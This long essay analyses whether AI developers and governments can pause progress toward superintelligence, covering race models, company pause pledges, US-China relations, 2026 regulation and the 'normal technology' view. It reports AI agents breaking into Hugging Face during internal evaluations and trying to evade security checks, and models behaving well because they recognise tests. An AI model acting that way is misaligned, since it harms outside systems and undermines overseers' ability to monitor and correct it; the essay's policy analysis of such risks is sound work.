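Going from two teams to five increases the risk in every column. A team's lack of caution matters only if it wins, so a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less reason to be careful than one with an even chance. The exception is when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

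More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely. If all the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

METR, Epoch AI and others regularly publish how capable the leading models are, so real developers are probably close to the case in the last column. Secrecy would not necessarily be safer, because the model covers only information about how strong the teams are. Information about how careful they are could build the trust that the high-danger game requires. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of agreements. They also treat every precaution as a handicap, although a company that prevents its agents from attacking strangers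 may well find those agents easier to sell.

### Promises to pause

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

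Anthropic's promise to pause had never been quite unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt.

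The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not arisen yet. The argument is valid if the company that pauses really is more careful than those that don't. In the high-danger game, a lone pause reduces the risk from 0.5 to 0.4. If it reduced the risk to 0.35, pausing would be the better choice even while the other side raced, but if it increased the risk, pausing alone would clearly be a mistake. Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals will reach Anthropic's conclusion, but they can't all be more careful than one another.

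On balance, Williams and Freund came to support the change because they think an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Pauses that happened

OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In late September it stopped training again, which Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, counted as its second pause since July. Between the two pauses it launched GPT-6 Astra.

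Anthropic went further by slowing down without an incident forcing it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

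The 14-day wait is a mild restriction, since researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose about three days of work by waiting. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and they would then lose 12 to 18 days of work on the same assumption.

Anthropic's six-week training delay probably weakens its position against competitors. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It may also set Anthropic back more than it would have a year earlier. METR's staff spent from August to October inside Anthropic and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of Anthropic's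 own use of AI. This is better evidence of acceleration than the company's own figures on Claude's share of the work. If a rival has sped up just as much, six weeks now gives it as much of an advantage as twelve weeks used to.

These pauses refute the claim that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. But premise 4 is about waiting until somebody can control a superintelligence, and neither company proposed to wait that long. OpenAI stopped after its own agents had caused trouble, when continuing might have led to another break-in. Anthropic's delay was more voluntary, but Amodei measured it against the company's lead, much as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

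Companies also kept releasing models. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the companies supporting Amodei's call for a slowdown had named a forthcoming model it would delay as a result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after that call, and two more models in November. It had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei says probably erased much of a lead of several months. That delay is the best evidence against premise 4, because four months is a long time in this industry, but Anthropic could keep developing its next models while it held back the release.

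### Racing to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

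There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety measures. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But these measures don't make a company lose its lead. There is no comparable record of competitors copying a measure that could, such as a long delay. The pressure to match competitors can also weaken safety, as Williams and Freund fear, if the company that others imitate relaxes its standards.

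Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, rejects the bargain for this reason. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. If he is right, spreading them faster won't make up for the time lost by speeding up the field. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of why Anthropic would notice in time if it were false.

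Employees are central to Amodei's mechanism, and some have tried to use their influence more directly. The July 2026 letter had signatories at four competing companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Democracy Now!, it said that society "may need the option to buy time". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls this ability "capability restraint" and distinguishes it from knowing how to build AI safely or measure the danger. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself.

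The signatories asked for the option first, so they didn't have to agree on when anyone should use it. The letter also suggests that many people inside the companies don't expect their employers to solve the problem alone. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic before his stock options vested. In *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Kim quotes him accusing the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Because he gave up money by leaving, it is easier to believe that he meant it, but that doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

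### Whether anyone can check a pause

A pause encourages rivals to pause only if they believe it is happening. The software newsletter Tech Trenches questions how outsiders would know that Anthropic had delayed anything. No outsider saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to continue. The 14-day wait also has a loophole, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

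Tech Trenches doesn't think Anthropic made the delay up. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences. The prospectus listed the delay as a business risk and warned that safety measures could slow the company down relative to competitors. This is fairly good evidence that a delay took place, but the prospectus was for investors, and rivals can't use it to check what Anthropic is doing now.

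Evaluators inside a company could check its claims against its records of what it trained and when. But Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A rival would also want to know that the evaluators would notice a secret training run and were free to report it.

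This matters less if the danger is high and a pause by the other side is even slightly believable, since 8% confidence was enough in the example. In the low-danger game, checking alone doesn't help, because each side wants to race even if it is sure that the other has paused, so some penalty has to make racing less attractive. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. They have an interest in saying so, since it excuses them from going first, but their claim fits the game if they consider the danger modest.

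### The United States and China

A government can impose the same rules on all companies in its own country, but not on those abroad. Tegmark says national safety standards would stop the race among US companies, but he considers the race between countries a misunderstanding, because there is "nobody to control this stuff" (Euronews, 2024).

The case for an American lead is serious. Very capable AI might give one country a permanent military and economic advantage, and an authoritarian government could use it to tighten control at home and coerce its neighbours. Amodei gives this as a reason for rejecting a pause. Trump has been less specific, telling a reporter in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams. In a November 2025 executive order, he compared the urgency of the task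 to that of the Manhattan Project.

How long the United States could slow down without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. Trump told reporters in July that the country was ahead "by a lot", and a Democracy Now! presenter said it had 10 to 12 times as many data centres as China. Neither claim measures how many months behind the best Chinese models are. Mowshowitz disagrees with Trump about almost everything on this subject, but he also thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

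China's progress may also depend partly on America's. Anthropic says Chinese companies have tried to extract capabilities from its models. If they learn a lot this way, slowing American development would slow them too, though they would still catch up eventually. A lead can therefore allow a temporary slowdown, but not an indefinite one.

In September, the Chinese government dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering" (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). Financial Express' *AI’s safety reckoning* (2026) concludes that China is unlikely to hold back while American companies keep advancing. That is probably true, but it leaves open what China would do if the Americans stopped. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to reject a slowdown that might keep it behind. Beijing's three-sentence statement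 answered some American executives, who had no power to offer it a binding limit on both countries. Later that month, the two governments agreed to begin a dialogue on AI.

Tegmark rejects this whole argument because he thinks there is no prize for winning the race. "If you manage to go extinct who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American," he told Euronews. He expects that the United States and China will stop racing because it is in their own interest, and will then press every other country to sign a moratorium that lasts until somebody solves the control problem.

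This depends on how the governments compare the dangers. In the game above, second place has a value of 0, but a government may consider a rival's victory a catastrophe in itself. In the high-danger case, that changes how confident each side must be that the other will pause before pausing itself.

| Value of a controlled win by the rival | Confidence needed before pausing is the better choice |
|---|---|
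| 0 | 8% |
| −100 | 40% |
| −200, as bad as losing control | 56% |

Even governments that agree on a 50% risk of losing control may keep racing if they fear each other enough. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that states may accept a high probability of catastrophe because they consider certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse. Tegmark's reply is decisive only if whoever builds the system is nearly certain to lose control of it, because then neither state needs to fear that its rival will build it and stay in control. Trump evidently doesn't believe that losing control is nearly certain, since he talks about winning.

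A government may also overestimate what it would gain by winning the race. According to Common Dreams, Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google), Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) warned in 2025 that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. A country close to winning might then have to fight before it could benefit from its lead.

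### Cloning and nuclear weapons

People who favour a halt often point to human cloning as proof that humanity can decline to build something. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning of people. A 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding, and 34 countries voted against it, but nobody is known to have cloned a person.

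Scientists and governments held back from cloning humans before anyone had done it, as they would have to with an uncontrollable superintelligence. But they had little reason to race. A cloned child gives a country no military advantage and a company no obvious product, and the method was unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The rules could also survive a violation. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, which broke a similar taboo, China sent him to prison and the taboo held. A single violation of a ban on superintelligence might create a system that nobody could control.

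The incentives in the nuclear arms race more closely resemble those in the race to build superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared falling behind and deeply distrusted each other, yet they eventually agreed to limits. Worldwide stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today.

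The timing of nuclear arms control is much less encouraging. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came 18 years after Hiroshima, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had enormous arsenals. They had time to learn because a warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it. Each side could also threaten to retaliate, which deters a government from attacking but can't deter it from losing control of its own AI system.

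Arms control also depended heavily on what each side could check. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme for about two decades. Satellites can find a large data centre more easily than a biological laboratory, but they can't show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or designing a drug. A treaty on superintelligence would therefore need inspectors who could examine the computers, and governments would have to let them in before anyone had shown that the danger was real.

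## Whether law and government keep pace

Premise 5 is that governments are not acting in time to make developers wait until they know how to control what they are building. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the most capable models, and the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but none of these measures requires developers to wait.

### The pacing problem

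Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and other scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between new technology and the law. A company can release a model as soon as it is ready, but a legislature has to learn what the technology does, settle who will write the bill, pass it, and usually give companies a year or more to prepare. An agency then has to hire people who understand the subject.

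The EU's AI Act shows how long it takes to regulate AI. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

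Acting sooner is also risky. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too much depends on it. If the EU had rushed its first draft of the AI Act into law, the law would have missed the models that now matter most. But waiting is riskier than usual with superintelligence, because once the harm is obvious, it may be too late to change course at all.

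### Less regulated than sandwiches

Tegmark often says that AI is less regulated than sandwiches. He told Democracy Now! that getting rid of food inspectors would be the way to make New Yorkers worry about salmonella at every restaurant. The American Bazaar quoted an earlier version, in which he compared AI companies with restaurants and added that the AI companies lobby against binding safety standards.

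A New York restaurant needs a permit, and an inspector who finds a dangerous kitchen can close it the same day. No American AI law gives an official that power over a laboratory. But AI is not unique in reaching customers without prior approval. Most software does too, and nobody has to approve a sandwich before a shop sells it.

Drugs and aircraft are better comparisons for what Tegmark wants. A drug company usually has to run three phases of human trials, and it can't sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration accepts the evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, the factory and each finished plane. In both cases the maker bears the burden of proving that the product is safe enough.

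The closest American equivalent to drug review for AI is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Newsday (2026), it lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, whereas drug review is mandatory. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Drug companies can also read the rules before their review, but in September advocates were still asking the White House to publish the framework for the AI reviews, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

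Even a compulsory review would work only if regulators knew what to look for. A food inspector knows at what temperature salmonella multiplies, while an examiner of an AI model can measure some dangerous skills but may see good behaviour only because the model recognized the test. A regulator that knows less than the manufacturer may end up relying on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

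Approval before sale can also come too late, because an AI model, unlike food, can do harm before it reaches customers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

### What binds developers in December 2026

| Measure | Status | What it covers on loss of control | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | One of four risks that developers who follow its code of practice must always assess | Removal from the EU market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
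| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Evading control, if it could cause a catastrophe | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Begins January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Monitoring of alignment and unintended hacking | None |
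| US-China dialogue | Agreed in September 2026 | Incident warnings and human involvement in military decisions | None |

The EU has by far the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and order the company to restrict it or take it off the European market. However, the company could still run the model outside Europe. The duties also apply mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, so they might not cover a model used only for internal research.

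The three state laws are very similar and mostly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Illinois adds yearly audits by an independent third party, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from transparency to verification. In December 2026 only California's law was in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three together set a de facto national standard, which may become true.

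According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it could foreseeably help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties, including regular confidential reports on the risks of using models internally. These reports cover risks that approval before sale would miss.

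The auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The highest fine is only 0.6% of the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the state doesn't judge whether the model is safe. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

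The Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable even if the Illinois law had applied in July. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the agents hurt nobody. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to get around automatic security checks, so lawyers could argue either way. A developer has 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so incidents it doesn't notice go unreported.

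The White House Accord of 29 September responds more directly to the break-in. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it asks companies to prevent their models from hacking other systems unintentionally. It also asks each company for an internal team to check its safeguards, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

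The phrase "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title is misleading, because on the same day Trump told federal agencies to use it instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The accord therefore covers frontier AI in general and does not address whether anyone should build a machine that outperforms all humans.

The agreements with China are even thinner. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the wider dialogue is also meant to include sharing good ways of testing advanced models. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed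 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese state media, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called more broadly for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident. But OpenAI took eight days to trace the July attack to its own agents, and during a similar delay the American government would not know that it needed to warn China.

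### Eighteen months to the first audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin about 18 months later, on 1 January 2028. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times in between, growing about 23-fold. An AI that could complete 16-hour tasks at the start would be able to complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by the end. If the doubling time were seven months, task length would grow about sixfold. The first audit report might not arrive until late in 2028, by which time task length would have grown about 180-fold at the faster rate.

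Task length doesn't measure how dangerous an AI system is, because danger also depends on what the system tends to do, what it has access to and how well people watch it. An agent can steal a password in a minute or spend weeks on a harmless set of accounts. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as many times in OpenAI's own simulation.

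A law also does not necessarily go out of date when models can do longer tasks. A requirement for a yearly outside audit of a company's safety practices applies just as well to a model that works for weeks. A legal threshold based on the number of calculations is more likely to go out of date, because developers keep learning to get more from the same computing power. The 23-fold figure mainly shows how different the first audited models may be from the ones Illinois legislators had in mind.

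### The AI Safety Index

With binding rules this limited, a lot depends on what companies do voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade this in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

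Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The worst results were in existential safety, which includes plans for controlling superhuman systems. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D, and everyone else an F. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a lasting alternative.

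The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, has an obvious stake in this conclusion, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. It also chose the indicators and the panel, which includes Russell and Sneha Revanur, whose organization Encode advocates AI regulation. The panel is formally independent and has relevant expertise, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far its seven members agreed. The low marks for existential safety also follow partly from premise 3. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no company can have a convincing plan for controlling one, so a strict reviewer will fail every company.

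The comparisons between companies are more useful, since the same panel judged them all. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest law. This suggests that Mistral wasn't acting on the EU's rules for general-purpose models before the Commission could enforce them. It doesn't show that the law is useless, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before enforcement could begin.

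### Old laws and early laws

Hacking is already a crime, and a company that carelessly causes damage can be sued. Some people think existing law is enough for AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. But hacking laws generally require intent, and no one at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Two bills described in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) would let victims sue the developers or operators of AI agents that hack them, so their sponsors evidently don't think present law is clear enough.

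Lawsuits also deter companies less as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. That gives it a hundredth of the incentive it should have to be careful. After a permanent loss of human control, there might also be no working court to sue in.

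Others fear that early rules will aim at the wrong thing. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Rules can also protect big companies by imposing costs that small competitors can't afford. The Illinois law mostly avoids this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits, but the exemption would also cover a small laboratory that built something dangerous.

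Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* focuses more on the risk of abuse by the government itself. It argues that a president who could shut down any model might use this power against companies whose models say things he dislikes. It therefore calls for a clear threshold for government action and a judge to hear the case. Involving a judge seems right, and courts can act within hours when they have to. A clear threshold is harder to set. The one Cato discusses, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, specifies how much harm counts. But officials would still have to decide how likely that harm must be before they act, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the likelihood for loss of control.

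More encouragingly, governments moved quickly after the summer's incidents. The accord came about ten weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, and the agreement with China came slightly earlier, though neither is binding. The stricter measures of 2026 were under way before the break-in, and Illinois signed its law five days before it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also dates the Trump administration's more cautious approach to two directives in early June.

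Congress can pass binding laws quickly after a shock. In 2001 it put airport security under federal control ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. If the first serious AI disaster is recoverable, a response like that might come in time. The argument for premise 5 is much stronger if people can't recover from that first disaster.

### What the new Congress can do

The outgoing Republican-led Congress declined to pass laws restricting AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Proposals for the new Congress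 range from compulsory incident reports to a ban on superintelligence.

Under the Senate's usual rules, most of these bills need 60 votes to get past a determined minority, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats would then need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

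Some Republicans already support restrictions, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But lawmakers haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

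Congress could attach AI rules to a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign. Lawmakers are already trying this with limits on chip exports, which they hope to add to the yearly defence bill. States may also act sooner, since the Democrats won full control of six more of them. Without such a bill, a federal law that Trump opposes may have to wait until the next president takes office in January 2029. That would be too late if superintelligence arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2047, there will be five more presidential elections first, and premise 5 is much less certain.

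## The view that AI is a normal technology

Some critics think governments would be wrong to make developers wait, however much time they have. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who reject numerical estimates of extinction risk, have developed this position furthest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but dispute how quickly this will change the world and whether it will take control away from people.

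### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods, such as language models, from turning them into useful products and from people and businesses adopting those products. They expect product development and adoption to take decades, even if invention is fast.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they organized, hired and trained workers.

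Developing a product can also be slow. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. It could learn this way because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through experience, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. In many businesses, important knowledge isn't written down, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

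None of this directly contradicts premise 1, since a laboratory could build superintelligence while most hospitals were still learning to use chatbots. Slow adoption matters more for premise 5, because it gives governments time to respond, and for gradual loss of control, which happens only if AI takes over work throughout society. People might use those decades to set limits on AI, but they might also become dependent on it.

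One reply is that adoption has been fast. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers cost far more to buy, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people use each technology. Software is a harder case for them. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan acknowledged that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but said that these companies still need people, that they release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. Outside software, adoption is slow. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) notes that AI is solving open problems in mathematics while the columnist's bank still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer.

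Proponents of this view seem to be right that AI will spread slowly through the economy as a whole, but an intelligence explosion would need rapid adoption only in the AI industry. AI companies build the models, own the computers and employ the researchers who use them, so they don't have to persuade cautious customers or wait for a regulator. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes both slow diffusion and the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits.

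### Power and ordinary control

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject premise 2 as people usually understand it. They consider superintelligence an incoherent idea because species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with people who also use AI.

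Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In both cases, they think the best people are already close to the limit of what is possible. They don't count experiments in which AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give willingly. So an AI that raised far more than professional fundraisers would not refute their prediction, but it would make it harder to believe that people are near the limit of persuasion.

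Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is different, because a player working with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They think few important tasks are like this, because few depend on superhuman speed. Running a nuclear reactor does, but engineers automate the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. That arrangement could fail for Aguirre's overwhelmed executive if her competitors let their systems make every decision at full speed.

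A more basic problem is that people can use AI to match a powerful AI only if they can trust the AI they use. An assistant that hides a flaw in a plan doesn't make its user more powerful. The argument against premise 2 therefore depends on some of the trustworthiness that, according to premise 3, nobody can yet guarantee.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can control a system without fully trusting it. Having a person approve every action is impractical, and relying on alignment alone is unsafe, but *AI as Normal Technology* lists many methods in between. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what it needs for its task. A circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Designers can make its actions reversible, auditors can test it before and after release, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable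 ones. Narayanan and Kapoor hope such methods will keep even very capable systems from gaining enough power to do catastrophic harm.

This is a good answer to the claim that developers know nothing useful about control. For example, OpenAI's improved monitoring could have given people time to stop the Hugging Face break-in.

But the break-in also exposes a weakness in the argument, because slow adoption doesn't stop a laboratory from losing control of a system before any customer has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that organizations will give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical settings. They imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, whose owners would shut it down and redesign it if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips. OpenAI's agents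 were still in a less critical setting when the attack happened, which Platformer reported was "during internal cybersecurity evaluations".

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* contains evidence for and against this view. Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, which is how defence outside the laboratory is supposed to work. But in April and June 2025 the institute ran exercises simulating a loss of control at a frontier laboratory, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

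The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows its title phrase from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce even when their operators are careful. Perrow did not find this reassuring and thought people should give up nuclear power because of it, although his idea sounds close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

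### Competition and resilience

On premise 4, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies often compete by neglecting safety. Steamboat, mining, meatpacking and early aviation companies did so, and in each case regulation could make them bear the cost of their accidents. Among self-driving car companies, the safer ones did better. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no comparable race between countries over ordinary AI products, because a country that allows unsafe products mostly harms itself. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

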